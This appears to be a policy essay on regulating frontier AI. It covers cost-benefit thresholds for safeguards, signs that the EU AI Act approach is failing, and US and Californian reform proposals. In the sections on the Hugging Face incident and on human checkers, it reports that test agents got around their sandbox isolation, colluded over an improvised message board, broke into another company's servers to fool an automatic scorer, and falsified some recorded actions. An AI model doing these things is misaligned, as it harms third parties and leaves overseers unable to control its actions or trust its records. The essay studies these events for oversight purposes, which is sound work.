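Since tests rarely bring certainty, the judge has to decide how probable a crossing must be before safeguards are worth their cost. Call this probability p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, when safeguards apply to a model that didn't need them, and M the cost of a miss, when a dangerous model goes without them. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better on average when

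p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is twenty times as costly as a false alarm, the line is at 1/21, or about 5%.

A developer with these costs should apply safeguards to the model that passed the quick biology test, because a 14% probability is well above the level that justifies them. But the starting probability of 10% already justified them, so only a failure, which would have lowered the probability to 2.7%, could have changed the decision. For this developer, the quick test is useful only for showing that a model does not need the safeguards, and it stops being useful once every new model passes.

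The harm attributed to a miss (M) should include only what the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent only half of it, a miss is effectively ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the probability of a crossing needed to justify the safeguards rises to 9%. Weaker safeguards therefore require stronger evidence that the threshold has been crossed. False alarms also do harm. For example, Anthropic admits that it chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1's cyber filters, so they block some harmless requests.

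A government with the same evidence may reasonably decide differently. Suppose it is considering a law that would make every developer delay its models until they have strong safeguards. If the danger does not exist, the law needlessly harms the whole industry and its customers, and legislatures are slow to repeal laws. If officials think a miss is only four times as bad as this false alarm, their line is at 20%, and 14% is not enough. They may also start from a lower probability. If they first put the chance of danger at 2%, the quick test would raise it to only 3%, which is below even the developer's line.

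This helps explain why Anthropic's doubts about its model's biology capabilities were enough for it to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025, but gave it only a weak case for asking others to act. The company had to convince only itself, and it could relax the safeguards later if they proved unnecessary. A government would have had to impose costs on companies that disagreed.

The formula is only as reliable as the estimate of M. For a catastrophe, someone can always propose an M so large that almost any probability justifies action. If M is 10,000 times F, the probability needed to justify action falls to 0.01%, and no realistic test could bring the estimate for a model below that. A regulator using the formula should publish the ratio it assumes, so that critics can dispute the ratio instead of the tests.

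### Who has to prove what

Few policies state a probability like this. Most instead specify who has the burden of proof. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, safeguards apply unless the developer shows that the model is below the threshold, whereas under a proof-of-danger standard they apply only after someone shows that it is above.

The case for a "cannot rule out" standard rests partly on the harm that could follow from missing a dangerous capability, and partly on the developer's control of the evidence. The developer has the model, the staff and the test results, so if safeguards depended on proof of danger, it could avoid them by testing as little as possible. Proof may also come too late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial like Hong and colleagues' would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as theirs had.

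Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has recently argued for this kind of precaution. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei also wants the law to require a risk assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and to let regulators block the work if they find the risk unacceptable.

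Those who want proof of danger can reply that nobody can completely rule out a danger. Once models routinely pass the quick tests, a "cannot rule out" standard covers every new model, including many harmless ones, and no longer separates a model just inside the zone of ambiguity from one that is clearly dangerous. Biologists with legitimate questions then have to put up with the filters indefinitely. Repeated warnings that come to nothing may also make people less willing to listen when the evidence is strong. Benchmarks can also be misleading, as the wet-lab trial suggests. A government that had banned the models of mid-2025 because of their biology scores would have had to defend the ban even though slightly fewer people in the trial finished with AI than without it.

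I think "cannot rule out" is the better default, provided that the rule specifies how much doubt is acceptable and which result would lift the safeguards. If the acceptable doubt were 5%, for example, a model that failed the quick test would be exempt from the safeguards.

The standard of evidence should also depend on what the government wants to do. Requiring a developer to report its results and admit outside testers does little harm if the worry proves groundless. If missing a real threshold would do a hundred times as much harm, the formula justifies the requirement at a probability of 1%, so even the sceptical officials, who put the probability at 3%, should support it. A ban on releasing the model would do far more harm if the worry proved groundless, so it needs much stronger evidence, such as a pass on the hard test.

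## Signs that the current regulatory approach no longer works

When a model crosses a capability threshold, a regulator may only need to tighten existing regulation, for example by lowering a limit, raising a fine or hiring inspectors. The approach itself has failed when such changes don't help because the rules cover the wrong thing, apply too late, rely on someone who can't do the required checks, or demand something the company can't supply. Six signs can help a regulator tell the two situations apart, though each can be confused with problems that need only tighter regulation. Much of the evidence comes from the European Union because its AI Act is still the most comprehensive AI-specific law, according to an autumn 2026 overview on the legal website Mondaq.

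### The measured quantity stops tracking capability

Many rules for advanced AI use training compute to decide which models to cover. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this works only while developers improve their models mainly through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Pretraining on that scale takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide, so regulators could see who was about to build a powerful model and leave everyone else alone. If progress comes from later stages of training, or from letting a model reason for longer before it answers, a rule based on training compute may miss powerful models.

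Nicholas Caputo made this argument in early 2025, and GPT-5 soon gave it some support. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total because of its experiments. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the stages after it. From around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models improved those later stages so much that a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the later stages still cost $2 million.

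Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and training a model with a certain dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^25. If training methods improve so that it takes a tenth as many operations, 5 × 10^24, a model can have the capability without being covered by the law. The regulator could lower the limit to 10^24, but the law would then also cover many weaker models whose developers used compute less efficiently.

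Regulators who use compute as a proxy for capability can check whether ranking models by compute still gives roughly the same order as ranking them by capability. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Developers know how much compute they used, but outsiders mostly have to estimate it. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it also isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total.

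A compute threshold no longer works if changing the number can't fix it. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, told Out-Law that many models have probably passed the EU's threshold, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reached frontier capability with less compute than others needed. He concluded that the threshold should change over time. The first development is a reason to raise it, but the second is a reason to lower it. A regulator who faces only one of these problems can change the number. If both are serious, any number will cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones, so the regulator needs to measure something other than compute.

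Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite pressure from experts and EU governments.

A temporary dip in training compute would be a false alarm. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because compute for the later stages of training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. According to Caputo, the existing rules would also keep working if AI progress stalled, or if developers overcame the shortage of training data and pretraining drove progress again. One model that breaks the pattern is therefore weak evidence that the rules no longer work, much weaker than a mismatch that lasts for several generations.

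The AI Act has a partial remedy, since its compute figure only creates a presumption and the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. Caputo doubts this will be enough. Somebody has to decide which models to examine, and he expects a small office to rely on the compute figure or on a general sense of which few companies matter. That would fail if many more companies reached the frontier. He thinks China might cope better, because its algorithm registry has given officials practice tracking many systems.

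### Harm comes before the law applies

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI did not intend to release took part in a break-in at another company. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), with weaker safeguards than its customers get. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Each agent was a copy of a model working on its own task. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another or the internet, but they got around both restrictions through an internal service that supplied software packages.

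*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

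Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. In those cases a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

The AI Act was probably not written for incidents like the one in July. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and pre-market tests are therefore generally outside the Act, so it may not cover such an incident. He finds a similar gap in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers an AI model only if it is part of a regulated platform or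 search engine.

Others read the AI Act more broadly. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a company that uses a model for its own business can be putting it into service, even if nobody outside the company uses it. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Apollo Research considers this exemption narrow, because a company that uses a model to improve its products is not using it solely for research. This reading is plausible and would bring much internal deployment under the Act. However, it would not clearly cover the July incident, because the agents were taking a test and Apollo Research accepts that the Act does not cover activity before deployment.

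Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a third reading from a Commission official, who says that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Several legal experts disagree. Even if the official is right, the Act would apply only once the damage had begun. The threat of a fine might make developers more careful, but they would have had no duty beforehand to assess the model or secure the test.

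Developers hold nearly all the evidence about such incidents. Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read from more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But their investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigations into root causes, which it expects could take weeks or months.

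The Commission lacks information it wants about AI incidents. In July, its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But by November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen was saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and still had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

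A law that hasn't taken effect yet can be mistaken for one that no longer works. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, timing that a trade association quoted by Tech Policy Press called "an uncomfortable coincidence". That delay has ended, but the exclusion of pre-market testing is a more serious problem because it will still apply when the next incident happens. Legislators can fix it without starting again. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

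### The safeguards are more than one company can supply

In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic instead divided its safeguards into those it would maintain whatever its competitors did and those it recommended for the whole industry.

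Anthropic says it introduced its existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse on its own and at reasonable cost, but doubts it can do the same for higher levels of safeguards. SL5, the highest of the research organisation RAND's security levels for model weights, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. RAND, which Anthropic quotes, judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Anthropic also cites an anti-regulatory political climate and argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers might take the lead.

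GovAI adds that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so. A duty that a company cannot afford to meet may therefore distort the evidence about whether it applies.

Critics saw the change as a retreat under competitive pressure. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were rather negative at first, mainly because dropping the commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to others, whereas a published report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release will probably attract less attention. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because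 they had thought the promise was binding, although later versions of the old policy allowed an exception if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Williams and Freund ended up more favourable. They preferred that Anthropic say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would probably break, and they noted that the company had kept its existing safeguards. But they also pointed out that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should push harder for regulation if the problem is collective.

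Both sides may be right, because two kinds of safeguard are involved. Anthropic also moved RAND's next level down, SL4, to its recommendations for the industry, but the main obstacle to SL4 seems to be cost. If the law required SL4 of every frontier developer, none would lose ground to the others by paying for it. That would be a large change from voluntary policies, but each company could still be responsible for meeting the requirement. But if RAND is right that companies need the state's help to reach SL5, ordering them to reach it would fail however strictly the regulator enforced the order.

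The obvious false alarm is a company calling a safeguard impossible when it is only expensive. Companies have the cost figures and a reason to exaggerate them, so a regulator should check whether any competitor already has the safeguard and get a cost estimate from independent engineers. RAND's judgement is better evidence than Anthropic's because RAND does not have to pay for the security. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a slowdown, but whether the companies could legally act together remained in dispute. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, and the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, Mondaq reports.

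One company's safeguards also become less effective at preventing misuse as other developers catch up. In a review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI estimated that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If so, even perfect filters at the leading developer would only delay misuse. The delay may still be useful, for example by giving software companies time to fix the flaws a model has found, but a rule that applies only to the leading developer cannot extend it.

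### The human checker no longer checks

Some rules work only if a person reads and understands what a system does and can stop it. Such a rule may stay in force, and the person may keep signing off, even after this is no longer true.

OpenAI had staff to handle alerts and security incidents before the Hugging Face attack. In late May, a team noticed that agents were sending each other messages and accessing the internet, which was forbidden. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of the messages from May. The next alert that led to a full response came on 19 July, after the attack.

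This looks at first like ordinary human error. The staff misjudged a warning, and OpenAI could reduce such mistakes with better staff training and a rule that such warnings always stop a test. Five people could also nearly have kept up with the later board's messages, about 14,000 a day, if they had known where to look, since a person who spends ten seconds on each message can read 2,880 in eight hours.

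But the board was only a small part of what the tens of thousands of agents in the tests produced, and nobody could have read all of that. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Hiring more people to read a record does not help if the system can alter it. OpenAI responded by investing in automated monitoring and in safeguards that work at the speed of the agents. This may be the right choice, but a rule that requires human oversight would then rely on whoever checks the monitoring software.

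Approval rates are a poor way to tell whether reviewers can still judge an AI system's work. A reviewer who approves 99% of the system's changes may be careless, or the changes may be good. Planting known errors is a better test. Suppose a developer hides 50 faulty changes among 5,000. If reviewers catch 45, they are doing their job. If they catch 5, the developer should give them twice as long and try again with new errors. If they then catch 40, the developer needs more reviewers, which is a difference in degree. If they still catch only 6, they probably cannot judge the work, and adding reviewers like them would not help.

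Developers hold the logs needed for such a test, so regulators will usually have to ask them for the results. Public measures are a weak substitute. For example, the share of research that Claude leads under supervision does not show how closely people supervise it. Developers may also lack the information. Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

An outside tester can also lose its role because developers don't submit their models to it. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AISI for testing before release, a first for a major model, according to Mondaq. AISI's testing is voluntary, so this broke no rule. A legal duty to submit models would fix the problem without changing how AISI tests them.

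### Capability outruns rule-making

If a law takes two years to pass, the models it applies to may be very different from those its drafters had in mind. The size of the difference depends on how fast capabilities grow. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. AISI's estimate in May was about 4 months. If a model can complete one-hour tasks half the time when legislators start work, and the trend holds for two years, the horizon grows as follows:

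| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.7 | about 13-fold | 13 hours |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | 64 hours, or 8 working days |
| 89 days | 8.2 | about 300-fold | 300 hours, or 7 to 8 working weeks |

The growth factor over two years is 2^(730/d), where d is the doubling time in days, so small errors in d change it a lot. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody can therefore confirm that the fastest trend has continued.

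A horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. The formula that Sinha and colleagues used for tasks with many steps helps explain why, even though it is too simple for forecasting. Take a model that gets 99% of steps right, and suppose its horizon then grows 64-fold because it makes one sixty-fourth as many errors:

| Length of task | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
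|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 99.8% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 98% |
| 5,000 steps | practically zero | 46% |

The longer horizon adds little danger if a harmful task takes ten steps, because the model could already do it, but it creates a serious new threat if the task takes 5,000. Success may also depend on things that a longer horizon does not provide, such as laboratory materials or a defender's failure to update software, and defenders can use better models too. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are even weaker evidence about danger in other fields. A regulator therefore has to determine which harmful tasks became feasible during the two years, and whether the rule depended on models being unable to do them.

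The EU's experience suggests that the delay is a real problem. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered systems built for specific purposes and had no definition of general-purpose AI (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Legislators had to add rules for models like GPT-4 late in the negotiations. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, about five years after the proposal. In early 2025, Caputo expected a British bill on frontier AI within weeks, but by September 2026 the government had not even published a consultation.

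Fast progress alone doesn't always mean that regulation needs a new approach, because some rules age slowly. A duty to prevent serious cyberattacks sets no limit in hours or operations, so it may suit a model from 2028 as well as one from 2026. The regulator should compare how long a rule stays adequate with how long it takes to change, which need not be two years. For example, the Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without waiting for a new law. But it has not committed to doing so, which suggests that shorter procedures don't help much if officials don't use them.

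### Officials act outside their own rules

Officials who face an urgent danger may do what they think necessary and look for a legal basis afterwards. If they do this repeatedly, the published rules no longer describe how the state regulates AI. Similar improvisation preceded the paradigm change in Hall's account of British economic policy.

The sign to look for is an order, or an informal demand backed by a threat, for which officials cannot name a legal power. Governments and the companies they approach have this information, and both may prefer to keep it private. EU law makes checking easier because a formal request for information from a provider of general-purpose models must state its legal basis and purpose, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But outsiders still need to see the requests, and Hardwareluxx notes that even the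 type of request sent to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public.

The nearest European case, which is at most an early warning, is the Commission official's claim that the AI Act covers a model once it escapes from a test. If the legal experts who disagree are right, fining OpenAI on that basis would go beyond the Act. But so far the Commission has only asked questions, and it is allowed to ask how developers secure and monitor the models they already sell. Disagreement about what a law means is also normal, and a court can settle it.

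Drastic action by a regulator can be lawful, yet it is the easiest event to mistake for a sign that the current approach no longer works. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act for general-purpose models, can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Even a recall that made headlines worldwide would be an intended use of the published rules.

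### The six signs side by side

The readings below are the most recent available at the end of November 2026.

| Sign | What to observe | Who holds the data | Latest reading | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measured quantity stops tracking capability | Whether models rank the same by compute and by capability | Developers; outside estimates from Epoch AI | GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 in compute; EU threshold under criticism in April 2026 | A temporary dip in compute |
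| Harm comes before the law applies | Damage to outsiders from unreleased models | Developers | Hugging Face attack in July 2026; further EU questions in November | A law that has not started yet |
| Safeguards exceed one company's means | Required safeguards that no developer has | Developers for costs; RAND and other outside experts for feasibility | Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 | A safeguard that is merely expensive |
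| The human checker no longer checks | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Developers | Missed warnings at OpenAI in May and June 2026 | One mistake, or too few staff |
| Capability outruns rule-making | Time a rule stays adequate against time needed to change it | METR, AISI and developers; public legislative records | Horizons doubling about every 4 months | Fast progress under a rule that ages slowly |
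| Officials act outside their own rules | Demands without a legal basis | Governments and the companies concerned | Disputed reading of the AI Act in October 2026 | Drastic but lawful action |

### The case that existing law adapts

A sceptic could argue that the events of 2026 show the AI Act working. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to address systemic risks, rather than regulating a fixed list of technologies. It also explicitly refers to the ability to find and exploit software flaws, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, it did roughly what the guidance under the Act already recommended.

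The Commission also acted quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, 27 days after its powers began. One set concerned safety and outside evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In September it was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

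Even the legislature has moved quickly on a narrow problem. This year's amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the Commission opened an investigation into such images from X's Grok tool.

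The sceptic can add that some apparent failures of the approach come only from a lack of capacity. The enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web. If they cannot examine every important model, the natural first step is to hire more people, and their workload does not show that examining models is the wrong idea.

This answer shows that regulators can update thresholds, question developers and ban a clearly defined harm without a new approach. But nearly all its evidence concerns models on the market or harm that has already happened. The Commission's own official said that the rules don't apply during testing, so in this area the law has adapted about as far as its wording allows, and perhaps further. More staff would let the Commission investigate the next Hugging Face incident faster, but would not give it the right to inspect the test beforehand.

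### How many signs should count

A regulator should not simply count the signs, because they overlap and differ in strength. The Hugging Face incident is the main evidence for two of them, that harm can come before the law applies and that human checkers can fail, so treating these as independent counts one event twice. Harm from an unreleased model is direct evidence that a rule failed to protect someone, whereas fast progress and improvising officials only suggest that rules may be failing.

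Regulators learn more by asking which of the four questions about a regulatory approach each sign affects than by counting signs. If compute stops tracking capability, the rules cover the wrong models. If an unreleased model does damage, the duty starts too late. If reviewers miss most planted errors, the wrong party is checking. One well-supported sign should be enough to change the part of the approach it affects, once a repair has failed or clearly cannot work. Waiting for three or four signs would leave a known gap open to protect other parts of the approach, which nobody proposes to change.

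Replacing the whole approach should require more evidence than repairing part of it. Companies and officials would have to learn a new system, and mistakes in it would be hard to undo, so a false alarm would do much more harm. A reasonable standard is two signs of problems that can't be repaired, affecting different parts of the approach and resting on separate evidence. Changing the goal also requires an argument that the old goal is out of reach even with a better start date, measure and checker. A need for safeguards that no company can supply comes closest to showing this, but state help with security could keep product safety within reach. Fast progress and improvisation should never be enough by themselves to justify replacing the approach, though they are good reasons to give a repair less time.

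By this standard, the EU has enough evidence to extend some duties to testing and internal deployment. Its evidence on human checkers is weaker because OpenAI's missed warnings could be a training problem. Planting errors would be a quick way to find out. The Commission should first repair the compute threshold. It could rely more on its power to classify models by capability and use the threshold only to decide which models to examine.

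When a regulator tries to repair a rule, it should announce in advance what the repair must achieve and by when, preferably before the next generation of models. Without a deadline, it can keep making repairs and never admit that the rule has failed. For the compute threshold, the Commission could have independent testers examine ten models just below the limit after six months. If two or three of them matched the best models above it, and no other compute limit would separate the two groups, the Commission should stop adjusting the threshold and replace it.

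## Choosing the regulatory approach that replaces it

A regulator who knows which part of the old approach has failed can look for a replacement that changes that part. Six proposals dominated the American debate by the end of 2026, and each repairs some failures while leaving others untouched:

| Proposal | What it regulates | When the duty applies | Who checks | Failure it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
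| Existing law with targeted additions | A few dangerous capabilities, plus society's defences | Before people get access to the capability; defences at all times | Mostly existing authorities | One company's safeguards cannot contain the danger |
| Regulation of the company | Developers that spend above a set amount | At all times, including during training | Left open, from the company's own risk officer to government inspectors | Training compute no longer tracks capability; harm comes before release |
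| Licensed private verifiers | Large frontier developers and their models | Throughout training, development and deployment | Private organisations with a state licence | The developer's own checks fail |
| Industry-funded standards body | Frontier models from any country | Up to 30 days before release | The body's technical experts | Tests go out of date; officials improvise |
| Federal agency that can block models | The most capable models of the largest developers | Before release, and later if a danger appears | Independent evaluators, then the agency or a court | Officials lack a proper power to stop a dangerous model |
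| Coordinated pacing | The speed of AI development | Before a developer trains or uses its next model | Evaluators inside the companies, and governments | Safeguards are beyond any one company's means; rules cannot keep up |

Five of these keep the old goal of preventing severe harm from AI systems. Only pacing might change it.

### Existing law with targeted additions

The smallest change is to follow Kevin Frazier's threshold-breach principle, which leaves most AI to existing law and adds new rules only for capabilities that create new threats. In The Regulatory Review, Frazier suggests three such rules to the US Congress. The first would require supervision of anyone using systems that predict protein folding or optimise genetic sequences. The second would require developers of autonomous systems to let testers attack those systems to look for weaknesses. The third would use hardware controls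 to limit the computing power available to systems with capabilities in sensitive fields.

Much of his programme concerns society's defences and would help regardless of what AI companies do. He wants Congress to pay for rapid detection of engineered pathogens, a classified database of threats that AI might design, and spare capacity for making vaccines. Infrastructure operators would get backup control systems with no connection to other networks. If a dangerous capability spreads from the leading developer to everyone else within a year, that developer's filters no longer protect a waterworks, but an isolated backup still works whichever model the attacker uses.

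Legislators must list the dangerous capabilities in advance, which is the weakness of this approach. A rule for protein-folding programs would not cover a general chatbot that coaches a novice through laboratory work. Frazier's testing rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents were taking a security test when they broke out. Frazier can reply that narrow rules based on national security have support in both parties, so Congress may pass them. That is a good reason to start with them, but they do little to fix duties that begin too late.

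### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a company's duties depend on how much it spends. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Their case against rules for models starts with SB 1047, a California bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, along with o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

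Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a legal definition of training compute would last long. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, legislators have to decide whether the lost computing counts. A harder case arises when a company uses a large model to discover a better design, then trains a new model on that design with compute below the limit. If the law covers the new model because of its origin, legislators must also decide whether it covers the models that this one helps to design. American states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state but not in another.

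A law could name dangerous properties instead, such as a tendency to deceive. But researchers disagree about how to measure such properties, which may arise during training, when they are hardest to detect. If the whole law applied only to developers who had found such a property, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

Some dangers lie outside any single model. A thief may steal a training method, or an employee may sabotage the system meant to detect sabotage. A company might own a capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask why hundreds of small models working in parallel should count as safer than one large one. The attack on Hugging Face by roughly 700 agents a year later makes this a strong point, since testing one copy would probably have revealed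 little about what so many could do together.

They consider rules for particular uses of AI even less suitable for frontier models. If a model acquired a tendency to deceive in training, its user can't detect it and may be the person deceived. Such rules can also be very broad. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services, and it covered even the small choices leading up to a decision. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm selects who sees the post.

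They model this approach on banking regulation. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug already on sale rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. An AI service is more like the bank's product, since its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding ways around its safeguards. If regulators oversee the company, they also don't need to define a "new" model. Developers could report at regular intervals on new capabilities in everything they are training, storing or deploying, and between those reports whenever they make a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially.

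This approach fixes two of the failures. Spending does not depend on which training method developers use, and the duties can cover tests and internal use. It doesn't fix the failure of human checks, because Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the duties should stop at disclosure or extend to constant inspection, as at a nuclear power plant.

A company could try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and with so few companies at the frontier, it would be obvious. A more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers who spend less. Suppose a capability costs $1.2 billion to develop and the cost falls by two thirds each year. A follower could develop it for $400 million a year later and for about $130 million the year after that, so the law would cover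 only the first developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They reply that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, and they recommend massive investment in protecting infrastructure, so Frazier's defences complement their proposal.

### Licensed verifiers and an emergency halt

In a 2026 essay, Dean Ball recommends letting private organisations verify developers' claims. California has the most detailed version of this idea. The state's report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", is dated 16 November 2026 (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The California Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered the work in September. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites agents that had defeated security protocols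 and apparent attempts to build biological weapons with AI.

California's existing law, SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check developers' claims. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that this approach was meant to produce evidence for later rules, because acting too early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave people unprotected. The new report proposes that the state set minimum standards itself. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and assess large developers continuously, beginning during training.

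According to Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's plan would give verifiers full access to the people and information they need, and let the state see their findings without redactions. Companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could forbid further development until they did. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for such laws, considers the plan much stronger than anything a government has proposed before. The plan's access rules would fix a problem with METR's investigation of Anthropic, where the company could withhold the most informative evidence from the public and no regulator had a right to see it.

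A verifier that depends on developers for work may be reluctant to offend them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state says it could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, and might assign verifiers to companies itself. Assignment is the better remedy, since a verifier that cannot win or lose a customer has less to gain from leniency. But Wiblin warns that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth, so California may at first have very few verifiers to assign.

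A licence also does not guarantee that the verifier can judge an AI system's work. If a company's engineers miss most of the errors planted in that work as a test, outsiders with the same tools will probably miss them too. The state could make this test a condition of the licence.

The report's emergency power is meant for dangers too urgent to take to court first. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order when the danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate.

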